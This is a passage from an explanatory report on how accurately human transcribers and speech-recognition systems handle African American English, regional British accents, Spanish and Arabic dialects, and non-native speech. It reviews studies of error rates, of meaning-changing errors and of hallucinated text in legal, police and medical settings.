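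Court reporters of all races expressed negative views of AAE. After the test, many told the researchers they wished the speakers used "better" English. Many had assumed from the voices that the speakers were criminals, and some thought the recordings came from criminal court. When a transcription made no sense, they tended to blame the speaker. Jones and colleagues nevertheless describe them as professionals whose training did not match their work, and say they all wanted to improve.

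These remarks do not prove that attitudes caused the errors, but other research makes it plausible. In an experiment by Donald Rubin that Rickford and King cite, American students listened to a four-minute recording of a native English speaker from Ohio. Students who saw a picture of an Asian face rated the voice as more accented and harder to understand than students who saw a white face. Rubin collected ratings rather than transcripts, so the experiment does not show how much prejudice would reduce a stenographer's accuracy. Attitudes could also lead to errors because a court reporter who thinks the speaker is talking nonsense has little reason to ask them to repeat the sentence.

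### How far the result applies

The 82.9% figure does not estimate how much of an AAE speaker's testimony reaches the record correctly, because the sentences were designed to be difficult. Real testimony also contains stretches with few dialect features, and some speakers use far fewer of them than others.

Isolated sentences also lack context. During a hearing, a court reporter would know whether the case involved anyone called Ben or Larry. That knowledge would prevent some errors but could cause others, because a reporter who expects testimony about a gun may mishear another word as "gun".

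The reporters in the test also could not ask the speaker to repeat anything. Under Philadelphia's rules, reporters are supposed to ask when in doubt, but many said they felt discouraged from doing so. At the Zimmerman trial, the court reporter stopped Jeantel twice in one short exchange, once to query "second later", which Jeantel clarified as "a couple second later". Asking helps only when the reporter notices a problem. It would have fixed "Wallets is the friend big", but the person who typed "We going to be in this neighborhood" believed it and would have had no reason to ask.

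In other respects the test was easier than court. The reporters said the sound was better than they were used to. They heard each sentence twice, nobody interrupted, and they often spent the last five seconds waiting. These advantages make it harder to blame the low scores on unfair conditions, but nobody knows whether they outweigh the lack of context.

Philadelphia may also be unusual, because Jones and colleagues attribute some of the errors to local accents, which differ from those of other cities. The 2,241 transcriptions came from only 27 people hearing the same 83 sentences, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. The reporters met the 95% standard in an exam, mostly on the speech of lawyers and judges, so we don't know how they would have scored on standard English under the conditions of this test. The study gives strong evidence that a certificate does not guarantee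 accuracy on AAE, but measuring the gap between dialects requires the same material in both.

### The same words in two dialects

In 2023, Walker told the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession that he planned to make this comparison for the private companies that transcribe interviews for American lawyers, and even hearings that had no stenographer. He would have native speakers of different dialects record the same content and send the recordings to these companies. With the same content, no group's transcripts could be worse because its members talked about something harder.

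In *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English and Standard American English*, Walker (2026) reports that both human transcribers and AI made more mistakes on Black English, his term for AAE. The mistakes often changed or hid the meaning in ways that would matter legally. In their *Introduction* to the book containing the study, Grieshofer and Haworth (2026) describe transcripts that placed nonexistent people at the scene. They trace such mistakes to unfamiliar sounds, grammar and vocabulary, and to a lack of cultural knowledge, including of typical names. The Philadelphia reporters also invented people, so this kind of error extends beyond one city's stenographers.

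Given these results, a lawyer who distrusts automatic transcription of AAE cannot assume that paying for a human transcriber removes the disadvantage. Which of the two serves AAE speakers better is a separate question that depends on the service and on how quickly recognisers improve.

The speakers of Black English in Walker's study were men, a group that American courts and prisons deal with disproportionately, so the results may not hold for women. Native speakers read each dialect, which makes the speech authentic, but it also means that different people read the two versions, and some voices are clearer than others. Walker says only that, if the results generalise, many transcripts now in use contain more legally important mistakes for Black English speakers.

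### Police typists in England and Wales

The typists who transcribe police interviews in England and Wales have no national standard to follow, although the interviewers are thoroughly trained and strict rules protect the suspects they question. Haworth found through interviews and focus groups with practitioners that typists decide for themselves what to write.

Haworth worries about two habits besides the summarising of long stretches of talk. Typists summarise the opening of the interview, where the officer delivers the caution and explains the right to a lawyer. If a suspect later says the explanation was confusing, the court cannot tell from a summary whether it was. Typists also leave out signs of emotion, so a reader may not know that a suspect was crying while answering.

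This research concerns how typists work and does not give error rates for different accents. It does suggest one way dialect speakers could be transcribed less accurately. Without a rule, one typist might keep a Yorkshire speaker's "I were at home" and another might change it to "I was at home". That change is harmless, but the same habit can remove meaning from a dialect the typist does not know. The transcript of the California jail call had "They got it" for "They done got it", which lost the marker of a completed action. The typist may have misheard the phrase or tidied its grammar, and the transcript would look the same either way. A written standard could at least forbid typists from tidying grammar.

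### Would a dialect test fix the problem?

Jones and colleagues argue that court reporters should have to show they can transcribe AAE as well as standard English before they qualify. American certifying bodies already require 95% or 98% accuracy, and their exams test speed and technical vocabulary. The National Court Reporters Association, which sets national standards and helps states with their own, says in a white paper that reporters can capture 225 or more words a minute. Adding AAE recordings to an existing exam would be a modest change.

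Reporters could probably learn to transcribe AAE accurately. The AAE speakers in the trial run made no mistakes, so the sentences are clear to someone who knows the dialect. One white reporter in Philadelphia got the stressed "been" right every time. Years on the job made no significant difference to accuracy, which suggests that exposure alone does not teach reporters much. A reporter who types "Ben" and is never corrected at work can't learn from the mistake, but an exam would provide that correction.

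Alger (2021), in *More Than What Meets the Ear*, gives a legal reason to require that court reporters be tested on common dialects. American appeal courts rely on the trial transcript, so Alger argues that a bad transcript can deny a defendant a meaningful appeal and violate the constitutional right to due process. She also proposes training people who work in courtrooms to recognise bias.

The exam would need a separate pass mark for AAE. If AAE made up a tenth of the exam, a candidate who got 98% of the standard English and 83% of the AAE right would score 96.5% overall, a comfortable pass. The exam would also need to count changes of meaning separately. At 225 words a minute, even 95% accuracy allows about 11 wrong words a minute, and one of them could be a missing "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence.

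A separate pass mark of 95% would create another difficulty, since none of the 27 Philadelphia reporters reached it. If their scores are typical, courts that applied the rule immediately could run out of qualified staff. Courts could instead phase the rule in, or assign the reporters who pass to cases with AAE-speaking witnesses. Either plan depends on effective training. Jones has helped to develop a course for transcribers with an organisation called CulturePoint, and so has a stake in such training. To show that a course works, researchers would have to test the same reporters before and after it, preferably on voices they had not heard in training.

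Courts could also provide interpreters. US federal courts do so only for languages other than English, whereas the justice system in England includes Jamaican Patois among the languages it covers. Jones and colleagues oppose interpreters for AAE. Rickford and King would offer them as an option, but recognise that some witnesses might find the offer demeaning. They quote an anonymous court reporter who had often wanted to stand up in court and scream for an interpreter. Although the courts had not recognised a need for AAE interpreters, the US Drug Enforcement Administration advertised in 2010 for nine AAE translators to help with wiretaps.

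Certification would also leave out many transcribers, because it covers court reporters but not necessarily the staff of private transcription companies or the police employees who typed the jail call. Rickford and King suggest that linguists who know the dialect should check transcripts before jurors receive them. That would catch errors no matter who made them, if the court still had a recording to check against.

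## How accurately speech recognition handles dialects and accents

Like the Philadelphia court reporters, speech recognition software makes more mistakes on some dialects and accents than on others. The best systems of 2026 are far more accurate than those of 2020, but the gap between groups has not reliably closed. Most of the gap seems to come from pronunciation, and the most likely cause is a shortage of dialect recordings.

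### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers lived in North Carolina, New York State and Washington, DC, and the white speakers in California. The researchers cut 2,141 excerpts for each group, 19.8 hours in all, in which only the interviewee spoke. They matched the excerpts by length and the speaker's age and gender.

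All five systems were less accurate for the Black speakers, with an average word error rate (WER) of 35%, against 19% for the white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. Even Microsoft's system had a higher WER for Black speakers than Apple's had for white speakers.

Error rates also varied widely among the Black speakers. WER averaged 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, while white men and women were only four points apart. In Princeville, where speakers used the most features of African American English (AAE), the median excerpt had a WER of 38%. In Rochester, where they used the fewest, the median was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

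The Black and white speakers' interviews in this comparison came from separate projects, so differences in microphones and rooms may have added to the gap. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* that sound quality varies within the collection that supplied the Black speakers' interviews. They still found a gap when they tested recordings of consistent quality from a single region.

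### Tracing the gap to pronunciation

Koenecke and colleagues looked for evidence of three possible reasons a recogniser transcribes AAE badly: its vocabulary lacks some of the words, its language model gives the sentences low probability, or its acoustic model misidentifies the sounds.

The researchers estimated each system's vocabulary by listing every word it produced anywhere in the test. For both groups, these lists covered 98 to 99% of the words people said, so words missing from a system's vocabulary could not explain much of the gap.

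The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers tested three public ones instead. These models assigned low probabilities to some AAE sentences, such as "he a pastor", but across all the excerpts they predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, probably in part because the Black speakers used fewer different words. If accuracy depended only on the language model, the software should have been slightly more accurate for the Black speakers.

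Finally, the researchers compared short phrases that both Black and white speakers had said. The words and grammar were the same, so any difference in errors had to come from the sound. The gap was as large as in the full test, and Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* reports that the software was twice as likely to misunderstand the Black speakers.

This comparison could not measure the effect of AAE grammar, because it included only phrases that white speakers had also said, but other researchers have found such an effect. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, cite work showing that recognisers have trouble with the habitual "be". Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, write that the software also makes more errors on the words around it. A construction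 like this can cause serious errors in the sentences that contain it and still add little to the average error rate over many hours of speech.

Scott and colleagues also held the words constant. They recorded 16 people from Washington State, four from each of four groups: African Americans, white Americans, ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers and members of the Yakama, a Native American people. Everyone read words from a list in the same short sentence, "write ... today". The table gives the WER of each system.

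| System | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

Grammar cannot explain these differences, since everyone said the same sentences. The group with the most errors varied by supplier. IBM's system did equally well on African American and white speakers but got over a third of the ChicanX speakers' words wrong. Each group had only four people, so one unusual voice can shift its average by several points. The researchers ran the test in 2022, so it cannot show how these companies' current products perform.

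### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Walker's 2026 comparison of transcription services still found that both software and human transcribers made more errors on African American English (AAE) than on standard English. However, it tested the services at only one point in time, and measuring a trend would require testing older and newer systems on the same recordings.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings, most with many speakers whose first language is not English. In each set, they measured the gap in average WER between a standard accent, usually mainstream US English, and the accent with the highest average WER. Averaged over the period, the gap ranged from 9 points between southern British and Irish English to 26 points between mainstream US and Vietnamese-accented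 English.

The gap narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. In one, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, a set of British and Irish accents, the gap shrank at first but grew again with the latest releases. The newest system's gap was 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period.

The other six gaps may have narrowed modestly without the test detecting it, because with only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap has to reach about 0.5 to be significant. Still, the results show that nobody can count on the next system to be fairer.

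Newer systems were sometimes much worse. On one set of short sentences, WER for speakers whose first language was Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS than with the older system, a version of OpenAI's Whisper. Meta designed MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and accuracy on English was not the main aim. Still, an organisation that replaced this version of Whisper with MMS would have lost most of what these speakers said.

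Metzger and colleagues also averaged the losses in every case where a later system did worse than an earlier one. On the same sentences, the average was 14.4 points for Nkore-accented English and 2.6 points for mainstream US English.

They attribute the difference to how developers test. Developers normally run a new recogniser on standard sets of recordings before releasing it, and a sudden drop in accuracy signals a problem. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 of these evaluations in the developers' reports on the systems, and only 12 considered accent variety. All the developers tested mainstream US English, often in several settings, so they would notice if a new design made its recognition less accurate. They could easily miss the same drop in accuracy for a Ugandan accent.

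### Spanish captions and Arabic dictation

The size of the gap also depends on the language. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, uploaded recordings of 278 speakers from seven Spanish-speaking countries or territories and scored YouTube's automatic captions. The word error rate (WER) ranged from 16% for Puerto Rico, whose speakers in the sample were all women, to 24% for Argentina. This eight-point gap is much smaller than the 25-point gap Rachael Tatman found in 2017 between Scottish and Californian English on YouTube. The software may have improved since then, or the Spanish dialects may differ less from one another.

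Loudness predicted errors better than country did. Once Jimenez and Kern included loudness in their model, the differences between countries were no longer statistically significant. But the Mexican recordings came from TEDx talks and the others came from volunteers who recorded prompts, so loudness may partly reflect the equipment and the room. An organisation that compared captions by nationality alone could attribute errors to dialect when the microphones caused them.

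More recent systems appear to do better on some of the same Spanish recordings. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven dictation systems in October and November 2026. On 20 Puerto Rican clips from the collection Jimenez and Kern had used, word error rates ranged from 3.7% to 8.9%. Part of the improvement comes from scoring, because Jimenez and Kern counted differences in capitalization as errors and Mansoor and colleagues ignored them.

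Arabic dialects were much harder to transcribe. WER ranged from 2.6% to 14.3% on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and writing, from 28% to 39% on Saudi Arabic, and from 49% to 62% on Emirati Arabic. Even recent products from leading AI companies, such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, got about half of the Emirati words wrong. Where a provider offered a setting for the speaker's region, using it made almost no difference. Switching provider would not have helped much either, since 14 of the 20 Emirati clips had a WER above 30% on all eleven systems.

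These figures probably overstate the effect of dialect. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so a system can write the right word and still be marked wrong because the reference transcript spells it differently. The standard Arabic clips were read sentences, while the dialect clips came from other collections with different recording conditions. Each set had only 20 clips. Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that sells dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, although they have published their code and all the transcripts. Even with these problems, the systems still seem unlikely to handle Emirati Arabic nearly as well as standard Arabic.

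### Measuring the gap in points or as a ratio

Whether the gap is closing also depends on how it is measured. Subtracting the lower WER from the higher gives the extra errors per hundred words, and dividing the higher by the lower gives their ratio. One can shrink while the other grows.

| Test | Lower WER | Higher WER | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five systems, white and Black speakers (Koenecke and colleagues) | 19% | 35% | 16 | 1.8 |
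| IBM, white and ChicanX speakers (Scott and colleagues) | 21% | 35% | 14 | 1.7 |
| Amazon, white and ChicanX speakers (Scott and colleagues) | 7% | 13% | 6 | 1.9 |
| YouTube, Puerto Rican and Argentinian Spanish (Jimenez and Kern) | 16% | 24% | 8 | 1.5 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro, standard and Emirati Arabic (Mansoor and colleagues) | 14.3% | 57.1% | 42.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, standard and Emirati Arabic (Mansoor and colleagues) | 2.6% | 48.8% | 46.2 | 18.8 |

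ChicanX speakers would be better off with Amazon's system than with IBM's, because Amazon's makes far fewer mistakes on their speech. The gap between its error rates for ChicanX and white speakers is also less than half as large in percentage points. But the ratio between those rates is slightly higher for Amazon, because its error rate for white speakers is lower than IBM's by an even larger proportion.

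Tests from 2020 and 2026 suggest that the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers has shrunk in percentage points but grown as a ratio. In 2020, the five systems' average word error rate was 16 points higher for Black speakers than for white speakers, or 1.8 times as high. In the 2026 test by Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR got 8.45% of words wrong for Black speakers, which was three times its rate for white speakers but less than six points higher. The two tests used different recordings, so the comparison is inexact.

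The ratio of two error rates becomes unstable as the lower rate approaches zero. Gemini's ratio for Arabic is nearly five times AssemblyAI's, mainly because Gemini made so few mistakes on standard Arabic. If we count correct words instead of errors, AssemblyAI's accuracy is slightly less equal across the two varieties than Gemini's. Leaving aside inserted words, Gemini got about 97% of standard and 51% of Emirati words right, a ratio of 1.9. AssemblyAI got about 86% and 43%, a ratio of 2.0.

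### What the software mishears on Tyneside

Serditova and Tang examined individual transcription errors to find out which features of a dialect cause them. They used interviews with 83 people from the Newcastle area in north-east England, whose dialect is one of the hardest in Britain for speech recognition. They transcribed the interviews with Rev AI, the most accurate of four systems in an earlier trial. Set to UK English, it had an average word error rate of 32%.

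Two trained phoneticians then listened to the recordings and classified 3,005 errors that they could trace to the dialect. Pronunciation caused 61% of them, and local words caused 20%. In another 10%, the software replaced a dialect form with a standard one, as when "me life" became "my life". Grammar accounted for 8%. These shares leave out errors caused by noise or overlapping speech. The study had no comparison group of standard English speakers, so it doesn't show how much higher the error rate is for dialect speakers.

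Vowels caused the most trouble. To an outsider, some Newcastle speakers' "like" sounds like "lake", and the software transcribed it that way. It also turned "wife's" into "was" and "see" into "say". In southern English, the vowel in "face" glides from one sound towards another, while many Newcastle speakers hold it steady or glide in a different direction. Serditova and Tang measured this vowel and the one in "goat" in 12 speakers. The speakers whose vowels the software got wrong most often tended to have the most local pronunciations. For a woman with strong southern-style glides, it made only one such error. The study therefore links the errors to measurable differences in sound as well as to the listeners' judgment.

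Glottal stops caused 23% of the pronunciation errors. A glottal stop is the catch in the throat that replaces the "t" in some pronunciations of "bottle". Newcastle speakers can use a similar sound for "p", "t" and "k" in the middle of a word, which gives the software less evidence of the consonant. The software transcribed "Saturday" as "Sunday", "convicts" as "comics" and "compensation" as "conversation".

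Rev AI also had trouble with local grammar. It wrote "before" for "me father", meaning "my father", and sometimes turned "meself" into "Michelle". The Philadelphia court reporters had also invented people when they heard unfamiliar grammar. The local word the software most often got wrong was "aye", meaning yes, which is a serious problem in an interview made up of yes-or-no questions.

Scott and colleagues also attribute the racial gap in their test to vowels, but their evidence is weaker. They point to two features, pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently and pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike. Only ten of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the African American speakers coincided with either feature. Pronunciation may well explain the gap, since everyone read the same words, but these two vowel patterns cannot account for much of it.

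### The shortage of recordings

If nearly all the speakers in a recogniser's training data say "like" in a southern English or American way, it learns to transcribe the Newcastle pronunciation as "lake". Koenecke told Communications of the ACM that a lack of training speech from African Americans probably caused much of the racial gap. This is a reasonable inference, but outsiders cannot check it directly because the companies keep their training data secret.

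Research on non-native speakers supports a similar explanation. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested versions of Whisper and two Nvidia recognisers on six collections of English speech. They scored each speaker's first language by how distantly it is related to English. Overall, WER rose with this distance. For the small version of Whisper, expected WER was about 50% higher at the far end of the scale than at the near end.

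Cheng and colleagues also examined how the recognisers represent speech internally. A recogniser processes sound in layers, and ideally its later layers would represent a word similarly whatever the speaker's accent. In most of the recognisers, even the later layers separated speakers by first language.

Fair-Speech, a collection of speech from people recruited in the United States, showed the opposite pattern, with WER falling as the distance between English and the speaker's first language grew. Many of the non-native speakers may have sounded American, since four listeners who tried to tell them from the native speakers were right only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A speaker's first language, like their race, is a poor substitute for data on how they talk.

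Serditova and Tang cite several studies in which training on the target dialect, or on more varied speech, improved recognition. They also cite one in which further training made a system more accurate overall but did not reduce its accuracy gap between men and women. The choice of recordings therefore matters as well as the number. A thousand more hours of mainstream American speech could improve a recogniser's average WER without making "aye" any easier to recognise.

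### Correcting transcripts with a language model

The most encouraging evidence for having a language model revise a speech recogniser's transcripts comes from a 2025 clinical study. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-4o corrected transcripts of non-native speakers and recovered the accuracy the recogniser had lost on them.

This method suits medical speech. If a recogniser transcribes a drug name as "met forming" in a sentence about a patient with diabetes, a language model can use the context to correct it to "metformin".

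The speakers in the clinical study read from scripts, however, which made correction easier. If a script is in standard English, moving the transcript closer to standard English usually makes it more accurate. But when someone speaks AAE or Newcastle English, the correct transcript is itself in dialect, so the same change can introduce an error.

A simple formula shows how this affects the result. Let e be the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong, r the share of those errors that the language model repairs, and c the share of correct words that it spoils. Leaving aside missing and extra words, the new error rate is

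e(1 − r) + (1 − e)c

In an invented example, a recogniser gets 20% of words wrong and a language model repairs half of them. If the model also spoils 1% of the correct words, the word error rate (WER) falls from 20% to 10.8%. If it spoils 8% because it keeps "correcting" the speaker's dialect, the WER still falls, to 16.4%. A test that reported only WER would count this as an improvement, although the model introduced errors into 6.4% of all the words.

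A model given only the text is also unlikely to correct an error that fits the sentence, such as the Philadelphia court reporter's "Ben".

Mansoor and colleagues tested an ElevenLabs setting that removes hesitations, repetitions and false starts from transcripts. On English messages read in a quiet room, it cut WER from 12.8% to 5.1%, measured against the text the speaker meant to dictate. The same setting raised WER from 34.8% to 66.0% on Saudi Arabic and from 61.8% to 79.4% on Emirati Arabic. The researchers did not establish why. A customer who tested the setting only on standard English would have good reason to turn it on for all speakers, including those whose transcripts it makes less accurate.

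### From scripted texts to real conversations

Real medical conversations are much harder to transcribe than scripted speech. *Decoding disparities*, a 2024 study by Zolnoori and colleagues, tested four systems on conversations between nurses and patients during home visits. Amazon's general-purpose service was the most accurate, with a median WER of 39%, while Whisper's median was 84%. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* breaks down the results for Amazon's service by race, with a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients.

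Errors are harder to correct when half the words are wrong, because the surrounding words that would reveal an error may be wrong too. Amazon's service had a WER of 86% on remarks of fewer than five words, compared with 37% on those of more than eleven, mainly because it often recognised the words but assigned them to the wrong person. If a nurse asks about chest pain and the transcript attributes the patient's "no" to the nurse, a language model can guess who spoke, but the text may not be enough to confirm the guess.

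People also talk differently when they know software is listening. Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Many said they switched towards standard English or exaggerated their pronunciation so that voice technology would understand them. A patient talking to a nurse, or a suspect answering a detective, has less reason to do this. Tests based on prompts or commands may therefore underestimate errors in transcripts of such conversations.

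These results do not show that correction fails on spontaneous dialect. To find out, researchers would have to run a corrector on recordings of dialect conversation and separately count the errors it fixed and the correct words it changed.

Models that process speech directly use the audio as well as patterns of likely wording, so they can in principle check an unlikely phrase against what the speaker said, which text-only correction cannot do. Qwen3-ASR's low error rate for Black speakers suggests that this design can greatly reduce errors, but its threefold gap and the Emirati results show that not everyone benefits equally.

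The results from Mansoor and colleagues' English recordings are a little more encouraging. Their reader deliberately switched between American, South Asian, British and Irish English, and every system did about as well on the messages read mostly in a South Asian accent as on the rest. But this was one person reading prepared messages, and most of those in a South Asian accent were recorded with a fan running, so the effects of accent and recording conditions cannot be separated.

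## Errors that change the meaning but read as plausible

Plausible errors, which change the meaning but make sense in context, are the hardest transcription errors to notice. Figures from a study of Punjabi English speakers in England imply about 20 plausible errors per 1,000 words, even with only one voice on each recording. Speech recognisers also sometimes add sentences that nobody spoke, and they often assign remarks to the wrong person. A language model that turns the transcript into a report or summary can then remove the odd wording that might have alerted the reader.

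### Why unfamiliar speech comes out as ordinary English

Readers can spot some errors from the text alone. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "orchestra violence", which a reader would easily recognise as a mistake for "orchestra violins". A recogniser with no language model makes many errors that look wrong on the page. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of each test recording, more than half of the words such a system inserted were garbled sounds.

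A recogniser with a language model is more likely to get a word right when the sound strongly favours that word. In the earlier example, "gum" became "gun" because the sound favoured "gum" by only 3 to 2. With an accent that was common in the training recordings, the sound might have favoured "gum" by 9 to 1, enough to outweigh the higher probability the language model gave "gun". The same language model therefore changes more words for speakers whose accents the acoustic model handles badly, and it shifts the text towards what people usually say.

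In the newest systems, training can also weaken the link between the text and the sound. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, studied recognisers in which an encoder processes the sound and passes the result to a large language model. Developers usually finish by training the two parts together. The encoder can then pick up "linguistic shortcuts", keeping information that helps predict the wording and losing phonetic detail. In one family of recognisers, joint training left the encoder's output with less phonetic information and more information about meaning. In another family the encoder barely changed, so the problem depends on how developers train the system.

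A stronger language model can make fewer errors. In the blanking test, the small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in phrases it repeated over and over. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted only 1,353, of which 3% were repetitions. Its errors were also less obvious, because few were the kind of repetition that readers easily recognize as a fault.

### Twenty plausible errors in a thousand words

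Researchers have to judge errors one by one to find out how many a reader might miss. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, did this for transcripts of interviews with 13 men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English. They took up to five minutes from each interview, removed all other voices, and ran the recordings through CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper for word-for-word transcription, which had an error rate of 10.3%.

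About 60% of the errors were substitutions, in which the software replaced the man's word with a different one. For each substitution, the linguists judged whether the meaning had changed considerably, whether the new word made sense in context, and how similar the two words sounded. The first two judgments give four categories, shown here with invented examples.

| | New word makes sense | New word does not make sense |
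|---|---|---|
| Meaning changes | "I can't remember" becomes "I can remember" | "He took my phone" becomes "He took my foam" |
| Meaning stays similar | "He shut the door" becomes "He closed the door" | "I saw a van" becomes "I saw an van" |

Plausible errors, such as "can" for "can't", made up 32.4% of the substitutions. Multiplying the three figures gives the number of plausible errors per word spoken:

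0.103 × 0.6 × 0.324 ≈ 0.020

That is about 20 in every 1,000 words. In about 13 of those 20 (63.4%), the wrong word also sounded like the right one. Harrington and colleagues expect these errors to be the hardest for a police transcriber to find. Replaying the audio may not help, because reading the wrong word first can prime the transcriber to hear it.

At this rate, the transcript of a suspect who says 3,000 words would contain about 60 plausible errors. Many of them would not matter to the case. But the linguists classified only substitutions, and a missing "not" can be just as hard to notice. A police interview is also harder to transcribe than a recording of one voice, because people interrupt one another.

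The study had no comparison dialect, so it does not show that speakers of Punjabi English get more plausible errors than anyone else. A group could get more of them because the software makes more errors overall on its speech. At twice the error rate, with the same proportion of plausible errors, there would be about 40 plausible errors per 1,000 words. That proportion could also differ between dialects, and it might fall when so many words are wrong that the context stops making sense. Harrington's earlier results for West Yorkshire speakers suggest that word error rate (WER) is a poor guide to how many harmful errors a group gets. To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to classify errors the same way for several dialects, preferably with everyone saying the same words.

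### Sentences that nobody spoke

A hallucination can add a whole sentence to a transcript. In *How I Teamed Up With Academics To Investigate Transcription Software*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann (2025) recalls that when she and her colleagues compared commercial recognisers in 2023, Whisper had low error rates on most recordings but rates of over 100%, or even 250%, on a few. They wondered whether they had uploaded silent files by mistake, but when they checked the audio, they found that Whisper had added whole passages that nobody had said.

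In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of Americans with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, through Whisper twice. They looked for text that differed between the runs, because invented sentences usually changed from run to run. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method missed any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times. At a rate of 1.4%, a 50-minute interview cut into 300 ten-second segments would have hallucinations in about four of them.

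The researchers classed 38% of the hallucinated transcripts as harmful. Some contained invented violence, names or illnesses. Others ended with "Thank you for watching" or a website address, which would look out of place in a police interview. Whisper also added "That's my daughter" to one person's story about a girl and her cat, which a reader would find much harder to question.

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of people without it. Pauses probably explain much of the difference, because recordings of speakers with aphasia contained no speech for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the other speakers. The researchers suggest that Whisper could have the same problem with other people who hesitate more, including non-native speakers. The study found no significant difference by race, but only 27 of its 437 participants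 were African American.

These rates describe Whisper as it was in early 2023. When the researchers retested it on the 187 recordings that December, after OpenAI had updated the software, it still hallucinated on only 12. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no hallucinations on the same recordings, so the researchers believed that only OpenAI had the problem. But they had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, and another system might have failed on different ones.

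*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used transcripts from October 2023, before the update. It too found hallucinations only in Whisper, in at least 0.9% of recordings. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 were in recordings of speakers with aphasia, who supplied about 70% of all the recordings.

Later tests have found hallucinations in other companies' systems. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the most accurate recognisers available in mid-2025, four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia systems, on recordings of company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. The researchers chose 3,611 segments because the systems disagreed on them, so the results do not show how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use. All seven systems hallucinated, at rates from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper,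 the system in the Punjabi English study, to 43.8% for an older version of Whisper. A language model rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations as severe.

The most common hallucinations were short, such as "thank you", "okay", "yeah" and "yes". An extra "yes" does little harm on an earnings call, but after a detective's question it could look like an answer. An extra "yes" also hardly affects WER, and Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%. Automatic checks are not yet reliable. The best detector Barański and colleagues built for Whisper caught 58.5% of the transcripts that contained hallucinations, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

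Noise can also cause speech recognisers to invent text. According to *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recent systems, Qwen3-ASR, Fun-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25 to 29% of noise recordings that should have produced none. Results for Whisper large-v3 depend heavily on which sounds researchers use. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% on recordings without speech. In another test, Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). Body cameras record plenty of engines, sirens and silence, so an agency would need to test a recogniser on its own footage.

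Ginjala and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that hallucination depends on accent. Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 extra words for every 100 that people with an Indian accent read out, compared with 1.0 for US accents and 0.5 for Canadian accents. Most of the 495 words it added to the Indian-accented recordings were repetitions or small grammatical words, but about 46 were invented content. The five systems built on large language models each inserted fewer than 3.1 extra words per 100 on the same recordings, so switching to any of them would have removed at least two-thirds of the insertions.

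The accent with the most errors can change with the recording conditions. Inserting a silence three-quarters as long as each recording lowered large-v3's WER from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but raised it from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. A police force that tested the software only on continuous speech could therefore misjudge which speakers were most at risk of transcription errors in an interview with long pauses.

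### The right words from the wrong speaker

Because WER does not account for who spoke, Piza and Reid (2026), in *AI vs. human transcription*, assessed words and speakers separately. They compared automatic transcripts of 176 body-camera videos from a large US police department with versions that people had edited. The videos contained about 23 hours of footage from 73 incidents.

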